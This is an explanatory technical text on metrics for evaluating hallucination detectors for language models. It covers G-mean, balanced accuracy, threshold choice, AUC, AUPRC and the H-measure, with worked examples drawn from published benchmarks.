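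The chatbot classifier has a J of 0.70. Suppose one chatbot hallucinates in 5% of its responses and another in 10%. If the classifier's error rates are the same for both, it will flag 13.5% of the first chatbot's responses and 17% of the second's. The difference between the flagged rates is 3.5 points, which is 70% of the true 5-point difference. Two classifiers with the same G-mean can have different values of J, so a developer can't use the G-mean to determine how much a classifier will shrink a real difference.

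### Other formulas with the same name

"G-mean" can refer to two different formulas, so a reader who finds it in a table should check which one was used. Espíndola and Ebecken (2005), in *On extending F-measure and G-mean metrics to multi-class problems*, list both and credit them to the 1998 oil-spill paper. The first is the square root of sensitivity times specificity, and the second is the square root of sensitivity times precision, which, unlike specificity, depends on prevalence. For the chatbot classifier, the first gives 84.9% and the second gives √(0.80 × 0.296), or 48.7%.

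Their main proposal was to extend these metrics to more than two classes, which matters when a classifier has to identify the kind of hallucination. They borrowed two methods from earlier work on the AUC. The first compares each class with all the others combined and averages the results, weighting each class by its frequency. The second compares the classes in pairs and weights every pair equally.

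The choice of method matters a lot when one class is rare. Suppose 90% of responses are sound, 8% contradict their source and 2% add unsupported material. A classifier labels every unsupported response a contradiction and makes no other mistakes. The first method gives a G-mean of 97.9%, because the missed class has a weight of only 2%. The second gives 33.3%, because two of the three pairs include the missed class and score zero. Espíndola and Ebecken tested nine measures on eight datasets, and the pairwise G-mean tended to give the lowest values on the five datasets with more than two classes.

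### The threshold that maximises each metric

Tuning a classifier to maximise a metric also means choosing a threshold. If the classifier is calibrated, meaning its scores are accurate probabilities, then lowering the threshold past a score of t adds flags, of which a share t are correct and a share 1 − t are wrong.

A correct flag raises accuracy as much as a wrong flag lowers it, so the extra flags help only if t is above 0.5. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) states as a known result that the most accurate rule labels an item positive when its probability of being positive exceeds 0.5.

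For balanced accuracy, the gains and losses depend on class size. In the chatbot case, each extra hallucination caught raises sensitivity by 1/50, and each extra false alarm lowers specificity by 1/950. In general, the extra flags help if

t / π > (1 − t) / (1 − π),

which simplifies to t > π. The best threshold for balanced accuracy is therefore the prevalence itself, 0.05 in the chatbot case.

The G-mean multiplies the two recalls, so relative changes matter. Going from 10% to 20% sensitivity doubles one factor, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by only an eighth. Extra flags help as long as the true positive rate rises by a larger proportion than the true negative rate (specificity) falls. A ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, shows the stopping point. It is where the slope of the curve equals TPR / TNR. For a calibrated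 score, the slope at threshold t is t / (1 − t) divided by π / (1 − π), so the condition becomes

t / (1 − t) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / TNR.

In counts, this is t = TP / (TP + TN). If the chatbot classifier's current threshold maximised its G-mean, that threshold would be 40 / 895, or about 0.045, which is slightly below the prevalence because the classifier's sensitivity is lower than its specificity.

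Unlike 0.5 or π, this threshold cannot be known in advance, because it depends on TPR and TNR, which in turn depend on it. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) derives an equation of this kind for a broad family of metrics. Its solution depends on the metric, the prevalence and the distribution of scores in each class. For some metrics, the equation has a solution even though no best classifier exists. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (Singh and Khim, 2021) extends the theory of the best classifier from accuracy to any metric computed from a confusion matrix.

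Developers can estimate the probabilities, try different thresholds on labelled data, and keep the threshold with the highest G-mean. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* notes that the usual guarantee for this two-stage method holds only as the amount of data grows without limit. The guarantee doesn't specify how quickly the result approaches the best possible one.

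The next table shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the chatbot classifier's scores are calibrated and fall into five groups. Each row gives the three metrics for a classifier that flags that row's group and all those above it.

| Score | Responses | Hallucinated | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | G-mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 25 | 20 | 96.5% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| 0.40 | 30 | 12 | 95.9% | 80.8% | 79.0% |
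| 0.10 | 80 | 8 | 89.5% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| 0.04 | 100 | 4 | 80.3% | 83.9% | 83.8% |
| about 0.008 | 765 | 6 | 5.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

Accuracy is highest when the classifier flags only the first group, finding 20 of the 50 hallucinations and raising 5 false alarms. Balanced accuracy and the G-mean are highest when it flags the first three groups, which gives the earlier counts of 40 true positives and 95 false positives. With these scores, the classifier's poor accuracy results from the choice of threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it would beat the 95% accuracy of never flagging.

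The same row has the highest balanced accuracy and the highest G-mean here, but the two metrics can rank classifiers differently. Kuncheva, Arnaiz-González and colleagues, in *Instance Selection Improves Geometric Mean Accuracy* (2018), give an example in which the classifier uses a single measurement and labels everything below a boundary positive. Positives are spread evenly between 0 and 9, and negatives between 3 and 10.

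| Boundary | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | G-mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7% | 57.7% |
| 5 | 55.6% | 71.4% | 63.5% | 63.0% |

A boundary at 3 gives the highest balanced accuracy, and a boundary at 5 gives the highest G-mean. The boundary at 5 raises a low sensitivity but reduces specificity. Items between 3 and 9 all have the same probability of being positive, so no threshold on the probabilities alone could separate them as this boundary does.

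A common remedy for imbalance is to train on equal numbers of positives and negatives. With equal classes, the most accurate boundary also maximises balanced accuracy. Kuncheva and colleagues use this example to prove that equalising the classes need not give the best G-mean. They add that the theory does not show how often this matters in real problems, and that many experiments with balanced training data have succeeded.

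### The costs behind a threshold

A threshold also implies a view about costs. Suppose a response has probability p of being hallucinated. Leaving it unflagged risks a miss with probability p, and flagging it risks a false alarm with probability 1 − p. The two expected costs are equal when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − p) / p.

Someone who flags everything above 0.5 is therefore treating the two errors as equally bad. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 means treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who maximises balanced accuracy at 5% prevalence accepts that same ratio of 19, whether or not they realise it.

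The ratio depends on the class balance of the test set, and it can become extreme. The onset tokens that Gupta and Buscaldi labelled in SmolLM2's output make up 2.4% of the total, so maximising balanced accuracy there means treating a missed onset as about 40 times as bad as a false alarm. In Mistral's output they make up 0.48%, and the ratio is 208. There is no obvious reason why missing the start of a hallucinated span should be five times worse in one model's text than in the other's.

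With the G-mean, the implied cost ratio also depends on the classifier. It equals TN / TP, which is 855 / 40, or about 21, for the chatbot classifier. On the same responses, a classifier with 40% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity at its best threshold would have a ratio of 47. Two teams maximising the G-mean on the same data could therefore apply quite different costs. Developers who know their actual costs can avoid this by using them directly to set the threshold.

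### Three judges with the same balanced accuracy

Liu, Xue and colleagues provide a good test of what balanced accuracy leaves out. They compared five decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts, with gpt-6-sol, an OpenAI model that generates text. The decision models were jev (TypeSafe AI), d1 (Liquid AI), clef (Cloudflare), pplx (Perplexity) and gpt-6-luna (OpenAI). The benchmark has 9,852 items from six datasets and covers five kinds of hallucination.

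One kind of hallucination is context inconsistency, where a response conflicts with the source or adds unsupported information. The test items for this kind were the RAGTruth responses, 35% of which were hallucinated. Three judges each had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%, but they made very different errors.

| | pplx | gpt-6-sol | jev |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinations missed | 31.5% | 5.9% | 20.6% |
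| Sound responses flagged | 3.2% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.66% | 82.65% | 82.53% |
| G-mean | 81.4% | 81.9% | 82.4% |
| Macro F1 | 84.6% | 78.9% | 82.1% |
| Precision in the test (35% hallucinated) | 92% | 64% | 75% |
| Precision at 2% prevalence | 30% | 6% | 10% |

The G-means and precisions are calculated from the published error rates. The G-mean reverses the order of the three judges because jev's two recalls are closest together and pplx's are furthest apart. Neither order is good evidence that one judge is better than another. Liu, Xue and colleagues estimate the difference in balanced accuracy between pplx and jev at 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 1.6, and a one-point difference in G-mean could easily be chance as well. Macro F1 gives a third order, with pplx first, because it also depends on precision.

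The differences in error rates are much too large to be due to chance, and they would matter a great deal where hallucinations are rare. Prevalence near 2% is realistic for easy material, such as Cherif's grade-school science questions. At 2%, 10,000 responses would include 200 hallucinations. With the same error rates, pplx would find 137 of them and raise about 314 false alarms, Jev would find 159 and raise about 1,411, and gpt-6-sol would find 188 and raise about 2,822. Someone checking gpt-6-sol's flags would therefore read about 15 sound responses for every hallucination.

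Replacing pplx with gpt-6-sol would thus catch 51 more hallucinations but raise about 2,500 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra hallucination caught. When two judges have equal balanced accuracy, this ratio matches the ratio of sound to hallucinated responses, which is 49 at 2% prevalence. On the test set, where 35% of responses were hallucinated, it was only 1.8. A reader who considered the judges equal on RAGTruth might not consider them equal at 2% prevalence.

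Some of the hallucinated responses that pplx missed had little wrong in them. It found 57% of those with one marked error and 96% of those with three or more, compared with 91% and 99% for gpt-6-sol. The threshold may also explain part of the difference between the judges, since each verdict was the one with the higher probability. With a lower threshold, pplx would have caught more hallucinations but raised more false alarms.

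The tie occurred only on context inconsistency. Gpt-6-sol had the highest balanced accuracy on factual contradictions (81.6%, against 78.9% for pplx, the best decision model), logical inconsistency (77.1% against 73.3%) and broken instructions (78.9% against 71.1%). On fabricated facts, gpt-6-luna scored slightly higher than gpt-6-sol (82.7% against 82.1%).

The team also tried combining judges. On context inconsistency, pplx decided the 80% of responses on which it was most confident, and jev decided the rest. This gave a balanced accuracy of 84.6% at little more than 1% of gpt-6-sol's cost. That figure is somewhat inflated because the team chose the 80% share on the test items. When they chose the share on separate items, balanced accuracy was 84.2%, and the interval for the advantage over gpt-6-sol included zero.

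### When the G-mean helps

The best reason to report a G-mean is that it makes poor performance on a rare class hard to overlook. In ROSCOE, one of the datasets that Liu, Xue and colleagues used, 89 of 755 chains of reasoning contain a contradiction. Jev missed 81% of these and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. Its accuracy works out to about 87%, slightly below the 88% it would have scored by never flagging anything. Its balanced accuracy was 57.7%, which looks merely mediocre unless the reader remembers that the baseline is 50%. Its G-mean, about 43%, is more obviously poor.

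But the G-mean takes no account of precision, which is a serious weakness when hallucinations are rare. A second chatbot classifier might catch 36 of the 50 hallucinations and raise no false alarms. Its sensitivity would be 0.72 and its specificity 1, so its G-mean would be √0.72, the same as that of the classifier that catches 40 and raises 95 false alarms. Its precision, though, would be 100%, compared with 29.6% for the other classifier. Most developers would choose the second classifier unless missing four more hallucinations would do serious harm.

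The G-mean also doesn't show which class a classifier neglects. *On the Suitability of Numerical Performance* criticizes both the G-mean and balanced accuracy (the plain average of the two recalls) for this, since different pairs of recalls can give the same value. The paper calls balanced accuracy "AUC" when a classifier has only one threshold, so a reported AUC may be balanced accuracy. Liu, Xue and colleagues recommend publishing the rates of misses and false alarms for each kind of hallucination, from which a reader can calculate either average. The HaDes benchmark reports precision and recall for each class beside the G-mean, which largely removes the problem.

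### A lower limit for the AUC

The G-mean can also help a reader check a published AUC, because the AUC cannot be below the square of the G-mean if both come from the same scores and items. At any threshold, every flagged response scores higher than every unflagged one. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the hallucinated responses and leaves 90% of the sound ones unflagged. If we pair each hallucinated response with each sound one, the hallucinated response has the higher score in at least 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of pairs, which is the square of the G-mean.

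*HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that break the rule that the AUC is at least the product of the two recalls. Its detector compares several answers to the same question and looks for contradictions. On quiz questions answered by TinyLlama, the paper reports a balanced accuracy of 0.93 and an AUC of 0.74. A balanced accuracy of 0.93 means the two recalls add up to 1.86. Neither recall can exceed 1, so their product is at least 1 × 0.86, and the AUC should be at least 0.86. Either the two figures describe different scores or different items, or one of them is wrong. HalluCounter labels each answer separately and then takes a majority vote for the question, so one figure could refer to answers and the other to questions.

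## AUC: how well scores rank hallucinations above other items

Accuracy, precision, recall and the G-mean all depend on a threshold. The AUC, also written AUROC or ROC AUC, combines all thresholds in one number, so researchers often use it to compare detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets, uses the AUC as its main metric.

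### From scores to a ROC curve

Suppose a classifier scores seven responses. The two hallucinated responses score 0.9 and 0.6, and the other five score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold above 0.9, the classifier flags nothing, so its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are both zero. Each time the threshold drops past a score, the classifier flags one more response.

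| Score of the newly flagged response | True class | TPR | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | hallucinated | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | sound | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | hallucinated | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | sound | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | sound | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | sound | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | sound | 1 | 1 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, whose name comes from signal detection, joins these points, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. The curve goes up by a half for each hallucinated response and right by a fifth for each sound one. Its height is 0.5 over the first fifth of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9.

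Counting pairs gives the same result. Two hallucinated and five sound responses make ten pairs, and the hallucinated response has the higher score in nine of them. In the remaining pair, it scores 0.6 and the sound response scores 0.7. The two methods agree because each step to the right represents one sound response and adds a strip of area. The strip's height is the share of hallucinated responses already flagged, which are the ones that score higher than that sound response.

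When a hallucinated and a sound response have the same score, the classifier flags both at once, so the curve moves diagonally and the pair counts as half a correctly ranked pair. This rule matters for the chatbot classifier because its scores fall into only five groups. Each of the 20 hallucinated responses in the top group scores higher than 945 of the 950 sound ones and ties with the other 5, which counts as 947.5 correctly ranked pairs. The total for all 50 hallucinated responses is 42,815 of 47,500 pairs, so the AUC is 0.901.

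Random scores have an expected AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that sound responses tend to get the higher scores.

### What leaves the AUC unchanged

Halving every score did not change the chatbot classifier's AUC, and neither would any other transformation that preserves the order of the scores, such as taking logarithms of positive scores. *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) describes the AUC for this reason as a measure of how well a classifier separates the classes.

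The AUC also does not depend on prevalence itself. If each of the five sound responses appeared ten times, 90 of the 100 pairs would be in the right order instead of 9 of 10, so the AUC would still be 0.9. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) confirmed this with simulations in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They drew scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives from fixed distributions, and the ROC curves did not change.

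The AUC can still change if the extra negatives differ in kind from the original ones. Suppose the developers again add 9,000 greetings and other harmless replies to the chatbot's test set, and the classifier scores all of them below every other response. The AUC rises from 0.901 to 0.991, although the classifier is no better at separating the original 50 hallucinations from the original 950 sound responses. A high AUC on a test set full of easy negatives is therefore weak evidence that the classifier can tell hallucinations from harder negatives.

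With only two score values, such as 1 for flagged and 0 for unflagged, the ROC curve has a single corner. The area under it is

AUC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2,

which is balanced accuracy. *Immune Centroids Oversampling Method for Binary Classification* prints this as the formula for the AUC in general, though it holds only in the two-value case. For the chatbot classifier it gives 0.85, while the full scores give 0.901. A programmer who passes labels instead of scores to an AUC function gets the lower figure and usually no warning.

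### What a high AUC can hide

The performance of a detector with an AUC of 0.90 depends on the threshold and the prevalence, so the detector is not necessarily right nine times in ten. A simple model illustrates this by assuming that the scores of hallucinated and sound responses follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation. An AUC of 0.90 then puts their means about 1.81 standard deviations apart, and this distance determines the recall at every false positive rate. The next table applies the model to 10,000 responses, of which 200 (2%) are hallucinated.

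| False positive rate | Recall | Hallucinations found | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10% | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 1% | 30% | 61 | 98 | 38% |
| 5% | 57% | 113 | 490 | 19% |
| 10% | 70% | 140 | 980 | 13% |

The detector does not both find most of the hallucinations and keep most of its flags correct at any threshold in the table. To find 90% of the hallucinations, it would need a false positive rate of about 30%, or about 2,900 false alarms for 180 hallucinations.

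Because of such cases, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls the AUC potentially deceptive under severe imbalance, when a low false positive rate can still mean many false alarms. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) makes the more careful point that the AUC is based on rates and so does not reflect the number of errors. The AUC in the table is correct, but a reader also needs the prevalence and a threshold to estimate the workload.

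Two detectors with the same AUC can also behave very differently at the thresholds that matter. Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulations include such a pair, both with an AUC of 0.8. In one, "good early retrieval", many positives have scores that few negatives reach. In the other, "poor early retrieval", few positives score that high, but few score very low either. The recalls below follow from their score distributions.

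| False positive rate | Recall, good early retrieval | Recall, poor early retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 32% | 4% |
| 16% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 84% | 94% |

If there were ten sound responses for every hallucination and both detectors had a false positive rate of 1%, 76% of the first detector's flags would be correct, compared with 28% of the second's. The second is better only for someone willing to flag a large share of sound responses to catch nearly every hallucination.

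The two ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of about 28%. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) argues that crossings are common in practice because researchers mostly compare classifiers of similar quality. He cites a study by Provost and colleagues in which only one of ten datasets had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

### Partial AUC and recall at a fixed false positive rate

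The AUC is the average recall across all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. In the bell-curve example, where the AUC is 0.90, false positive rates below 1% contribute about 0.002 and rates below 10% contribute about 0.053. A developer who could never accept a false positive rate above 10% would therefore be comparing detectors almost entirely on thresholds they would not use.

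The partial AUC is the area under only part of the curve, such as the part with a false positive rate below 10%. Hand traces the idea to papers by McClish (1989) and by Dodd and Pepe (2003). Published values use several scales, so a partial AUC can be interpreted only if its upper limit and scale are given. In the example, the raw area up to 10% is 0.053. Dividing by the width of that range, 0.1, gives 0.53, which is the average recall in the range, compared with 0.05 for random scores. McClish's rescaling, which scikit-learn uses, sets random scores to 0.5 and perfect ones to 1, and gives 0.75.

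Recall at a fixed false positive rate is easier to interpret than the AUC. "30% recall at a 1% false positive rate" describes a threshold that someone could use, and a reader can combine it with any prevalence to estimate precision. Some researchers fix the recall instead, which suits a monitor that must miss very little. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors for incorrect tool calls (requests that a language model sends to outside software) and reports the false positive rate at 90% recall alongside the AUC.

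### The precision-recall curve

Lowering the threshold step by step traces a second curve, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical. The area under this curve is the AUPRC, also written PR-AUC or AUPR. A common estimate is average precision, the mean of the precision values at the scores of the positive items. For the seven responses, precision is 1/1 when the threshold reaches the first hallucinated response and 2/3 when it reaches the second, so the average precision is 0.83.

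Random scores have an expected AUPRC equal to the prevalence, because a random selection of responses contains hallucinations in the same proportion as the whole set. The AUPRC therefore changes with prevalence even if the classifier stays the same. Copying each sound response ten times lowers the average precision from 0.83 to 0.58 but leaves the AUC at 0.9.

Easy negatives can raise AUC without changing AUPRC. The 9,000 greetings raised the chatbot classifier's AUC from 0.901 to 0.991. Its AUPRC stayed the same because every greeting scores below all 50 hallucinations and so doesn't affect the precision at any of them.

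The AUPRC also depends on how the software joins the points. Saito and Rehmsmeier warn that straight lines, which are correct for a ROC curve, are wrong for a precision-recall curve. With its five score groups, the chatbot classifier has an AUPRC of 0.59 with straight lines, 0.57 with the correct curved ones, and 0.53 with the steps used in average precision. The baseline is 0.05 in each case. A difference of a few hundredths between two papers could come from the method alone.

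### Is the AUPRC better when positives are rare?

Many researchers believe that the AUPRC is a better metric than the AUC for imbalanced data. Saito and Rehmsmeier make the best-known case for the precision-recall plot. At one point on the ROC curve, their detector with poor early retrieval has 500 true positives and 160 false positives in the balanced set, but 500 true positives and 1,600 false positives in the imbalanced set. Precision falls from about 75% to about 25%, but the point on the ROC curve doesn't move. The AUPRC also differs between their two detectors, which both have an AUC of 0.8. In the imbalanced set, it is about 0.51 for the detector with good early retrieval and 0.23 for the one with poor early retrieval.

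Their second piece of evidence comes from programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, which code for small regulatory molecules. One test set contained 111 such genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUC of the five programs tested, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. The low AUPRCs mean that long lists of candidates from either program would be mostly wrong, which a reader would not guess from an AUC of 0.886.

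McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general claim. Their first theorem writes both areas as averages over the scores t of the positive items:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t),

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all items scoring above t].

The second formula holds because one minus precision equals (1 − π) × FPR divided by the share of items flagged. The two metrics differ only in this division and in the factor 1 − π, which is the same for every classifier on a dataset. When few items score above t, dividing by their share makes the false positives among them count for more, so the AUPRC gives extra weight to errors among the highest scores.

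Their second theorem makes this precise for the smallest possible improvement, swapping a positive with the negative ranked directly above it. For example, ten responses might be ranked by score, with hallucinations in second and sixth place.

| Ranking | AUC | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinations in places 2 and 6 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Upper one moved to place 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Lower one moved to place 5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

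Each swap corrects one of the 16 pairs, so both raise the AUC equally. The upper swap raises average precision more than seven times as much as the lower one. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between metrics should depend on which errors matter in use, not on how rare the positives are.

Their third theorem concerns datasets that mix groups with different prevalences. If the scores are calibrated in the group with fewer positives and its prevalence approaches zero, the correction that raises the AUPRC most will almost certainly involve only items from the other group. For a hallucination detector, the groups might be topics. A team that selects detectors by AUPRC could choose one that ranks answers well on topics where the model hallucinates often but less well on topics where it rarely does.

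The team tested this on simulated groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. At each step of one experiment, they generated 15 shuffles that moved scores by up to three places, then kept the one with the best AUC or AUPRC. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. Evidence from four public datasets, grouped by sex or race, was weaker. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the predicted bias grew as the prevalences moved apart.

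McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that the AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, and found 424 that make it. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim. The claim still appears in *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on imbalanced classification, which calls the AUC misleading under severe imbalance and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the AUPRC's superiority. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* disputes the claim, and lists the ROC curve's fixed baseline of 0.5 as one of its advantages.

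Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how well a metric describes one detector with how well it compares two. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that precision is more informative about the flags a user will have to read. But McDermott and colleagues are mainly concerned with comparison, and a metric that describes one detector poorly can still compare two fairly. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that AUCs look high, as long as the better detector has the higher one.

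Prevalence still matters somewhat to the choice. When half of all items are positive, the share of items scoring above t is seldom tiny, so dividing by it in the AUPRC formula has a limited effect. When 1% are positive, that share can vary by a factor of a hundred or more between the top and bottom of the ranking. AUPRC therefore gives much more extra weight to the highest scores when positives are rare, whether or not the developer wants it.

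McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern. A team that can check only the most suspicious responses is in roughly that position. For detectors that must miss very few hallucinations, or whose use is still unknown, they recommend the AUC, though they see no harm in reporting both.

*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both the AUC and the AUPRC for applications that must limit the share of flags that are wrong. The AUC puts no limit on that share. The AUPRC is based on the highest precision at each level of recall, but the user wants the highest recall at an acceptable precision. The paper defines a third area based on that criterion.

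### Hand's objection

Hand's main criticism of the AUC is that it measures different classifiers by different standards, whether or not one class is rare. Let c be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − c the cost of a miss. For each c, some threshold gives the lowest total cost, and for calibrated scores that threshold is c itself. Developers seldom know c, so they might take a weighted average of this lowest cost over a range of plausible values.

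Hand proves that one particular choice of weights leads to the AUC. If the weights follow the distribution of the classifier's own scores, then

average lowest cost per item = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

These weights can be odd, as they are for the chatbot classifier. Each score in the table implies a cost ratio, and the ratio's weight is the share of responses given that score.

| Score | Weight | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm |
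| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 2.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 3% | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | 8% | 9 |
| 0.04 | 10% | 24 |
| about 0.008 | 76.5% | about 127 |

More than three quarters of the weight falls on the assumption that a miss is about 127 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio arises because 765 responses happened to get a very low score, not because anyone chose it, and another classifier tested on the same responses would have different weights. Hand compares this to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on their heights. The harm from a missed hallucination depends on the application and should not change with the detector.

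His alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. It divides the classifier's average lowest cost by the cost for a classifier that cannot separate the classes, then subtracts the result from 1, so 0 means useless and 1 means perfect. Hand first proposed a standard set of weights centred on equal costs, but researchers with prevalences of 2.4% and 0.032% found that it suited rare classes badly. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) therefore moved the peak of the weights to c = π. At 5% prevalence, this gives the most weight to treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the same ratio that balanced accuracy implies. The paper still advises researchers to choose weights for their own problem and to report the standard version as well.

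Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the trouble comes from assuming the best threshold for every cost. Users often do not know the best threshold, and one that was best on old data may not be best on new data. They suppose instead that every cost is equally likely, and that the user picks an item at random and takes its score as the threshold. The expected cost then falls in a straight line as the AUC rises, with no weights that depend on the classifier. If both classes count equally, it is

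1/4 + (1 − AUC) / 2.

This makes the AUC a consistent measure of cost, but only for a user who sets the threshold at random. Even a perfect ranking then has an expected cost of 1/4, because the random threshold often falls in the wrong place. A developer who sets the threshold from known costs is closer to Hand's assumption and should compare detectors at those costs.

Both sides accept the AUC as a measure of ranking. Flach and colleagues note that the probability of ordering a random pair correctly doesn't depend on how serious each kind of error is. Hand and Anagnostopoulos agree, but consider this probability irrelevant to most classification problems, since items seldom arrive in pairs with one known to belong to each class. It is more relevant when the order of the scores matters, as when reviewers work through responses from the most suspicious down, or a program picks the least suspicious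 of several answers. Reviewers with little time, though, will care mostly about the top of the list.

### One test set with two winners

The choice of metric can change which detector ranks first, as happens with the onset tokens that Gupta and Buscaldi labelled in SmolLM2's output. The test set has 265 onsets, 2.4% of all tokens. Their simplest detector is a probe, a small neural network that uses a language model's internal activations to classify each token on its own. BERT-CRF adds a pretrained language model, which considers the tokens together, and a final layer that rules out impossible sequences of labels.

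| | Probe | BERT-CRF | Never flagging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.5 |
| AUPRC | 0.330 | 0.362 | 0.024 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.54 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Accuracy (calculated) | 96.5% | 97.7% | 97.6% |

The probe leads on AUC, recall and F1, while BERT-CRF leads on AUPRC, precision and accuracy. The published precision and recall imply that the probe finds about 103 onsets and raises about 220 false alarms, while BERT-CRF finds about 61 and raises about 52. BERT-CRF makes only about nine fewer errors than a program that never flags an onset, and all three accuracies are nearly equal. Its higher AUPRC fits its higher precision, since both are higher when a detector's most confident flags are correct.

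Gupta and Buscaldi use the AUPRC as their primary metric because the AUC can look too optimistic on imbalanced data. If McDermott and colleagues are right, this alone is a poor reason to prefer the AUPRC in a comparison. A better reason would be that users of an onset detector need most of its flags to be right.

The 0.005 lead on AUC is too small to be meaningful, because the results come from a single training run and the lead is less than half the standard error of either AUC. A third detector, which uses a model's attention patterns, has the highest AUC (0.931) and the highest AUPRC (0.371), so the two metrics do not always conflict.

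AUC and AUPRC conflict again in a check that Gupta and Buscaldi ran on their own method. Their probe normally reads the model layers that differ most between factual and hallucinated text. When they used randomly chosen layers instead, the AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.854, but the AUPRC rose from 0.330 to 0.380. At the threshold in use, recall rose from 0.39 to 0.56 and precision from 0.32 to 0.36. A team that looked only at the AUC would have kept the selected layers. The check was a single run with one random choice of layers.

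### An AUPRC of 73% that is worse than chance

High prevalence causes the opposite problem, because a useless detector can have a high AUPRC. In the endoscopy benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, RadFlag, which compares a model's repeated answers, has an AUPRC of 73.1% on MedGemma-4B, a medical model that hallucinated in 76.5% of its answers. Random scores would have an expected AUPRC of 76.5%. The failure is obvious from RadFlag's AUC of 37.0%, which is below the 50% expected from random scores and means that a hallucinated answer outscores a sound one in little more than a third of pairs.

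Lawal and colleagues blame such failures on "confident confabulation", in which a model repeats the same wrong answer, as the small models in Cherif's experiments did. In one example, another model answered "colon" in eight of ten samples when the image showed the cecum, one part of the colon.

Reversing RadFlag's scores, as Cherif did with three other methods, would raise its AUC on MedGemma-4B from 37.0% to 63.0%, higher than that of any other method in the benchmark that doesn't use the model's internal activations. But on MedGemma-27B, a larger version of the same model, reversing the scores would lower RadFlag's AUC from 54.7% to 45.3%.

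The AUPRC is also hard to compare between models. ReXTrust, a classifier trained on internal activations, has the highest AUC on all five models in the benchmark. The next table compares its results on three of them with RadFlag's result.

| Method and model | Prevalence | AUC | AUPRC | AUPRC / prevalence | Highest possible ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RadFlag, MedGemma-4B | 76.5% | 37.0% | 73.1% | 0.95 | 1.31 |
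| ReXTrust, MedGemma-4B | 76.5% | 93.0% | 97.2% | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| ReXTrust, LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 92.2% | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| ReXTrust, Lingshu-32B | 44.1% | 91.4% | 88.9% | 2.02 | 2.27 |

ReXTrust ranks answers much better on Lingshu-32B than on LLaVA-v1.6-7B, but its AUPRC is lower on Lingshu-32B because fewer of that model's answers are hallucinated. Lawal and colleagues chose the AUC as their primary metric partly because it is less sensitive to differences in the hallucination rate. Within one model, the nine methods' AUPRCs are comparable because all the methods scored the same answers.

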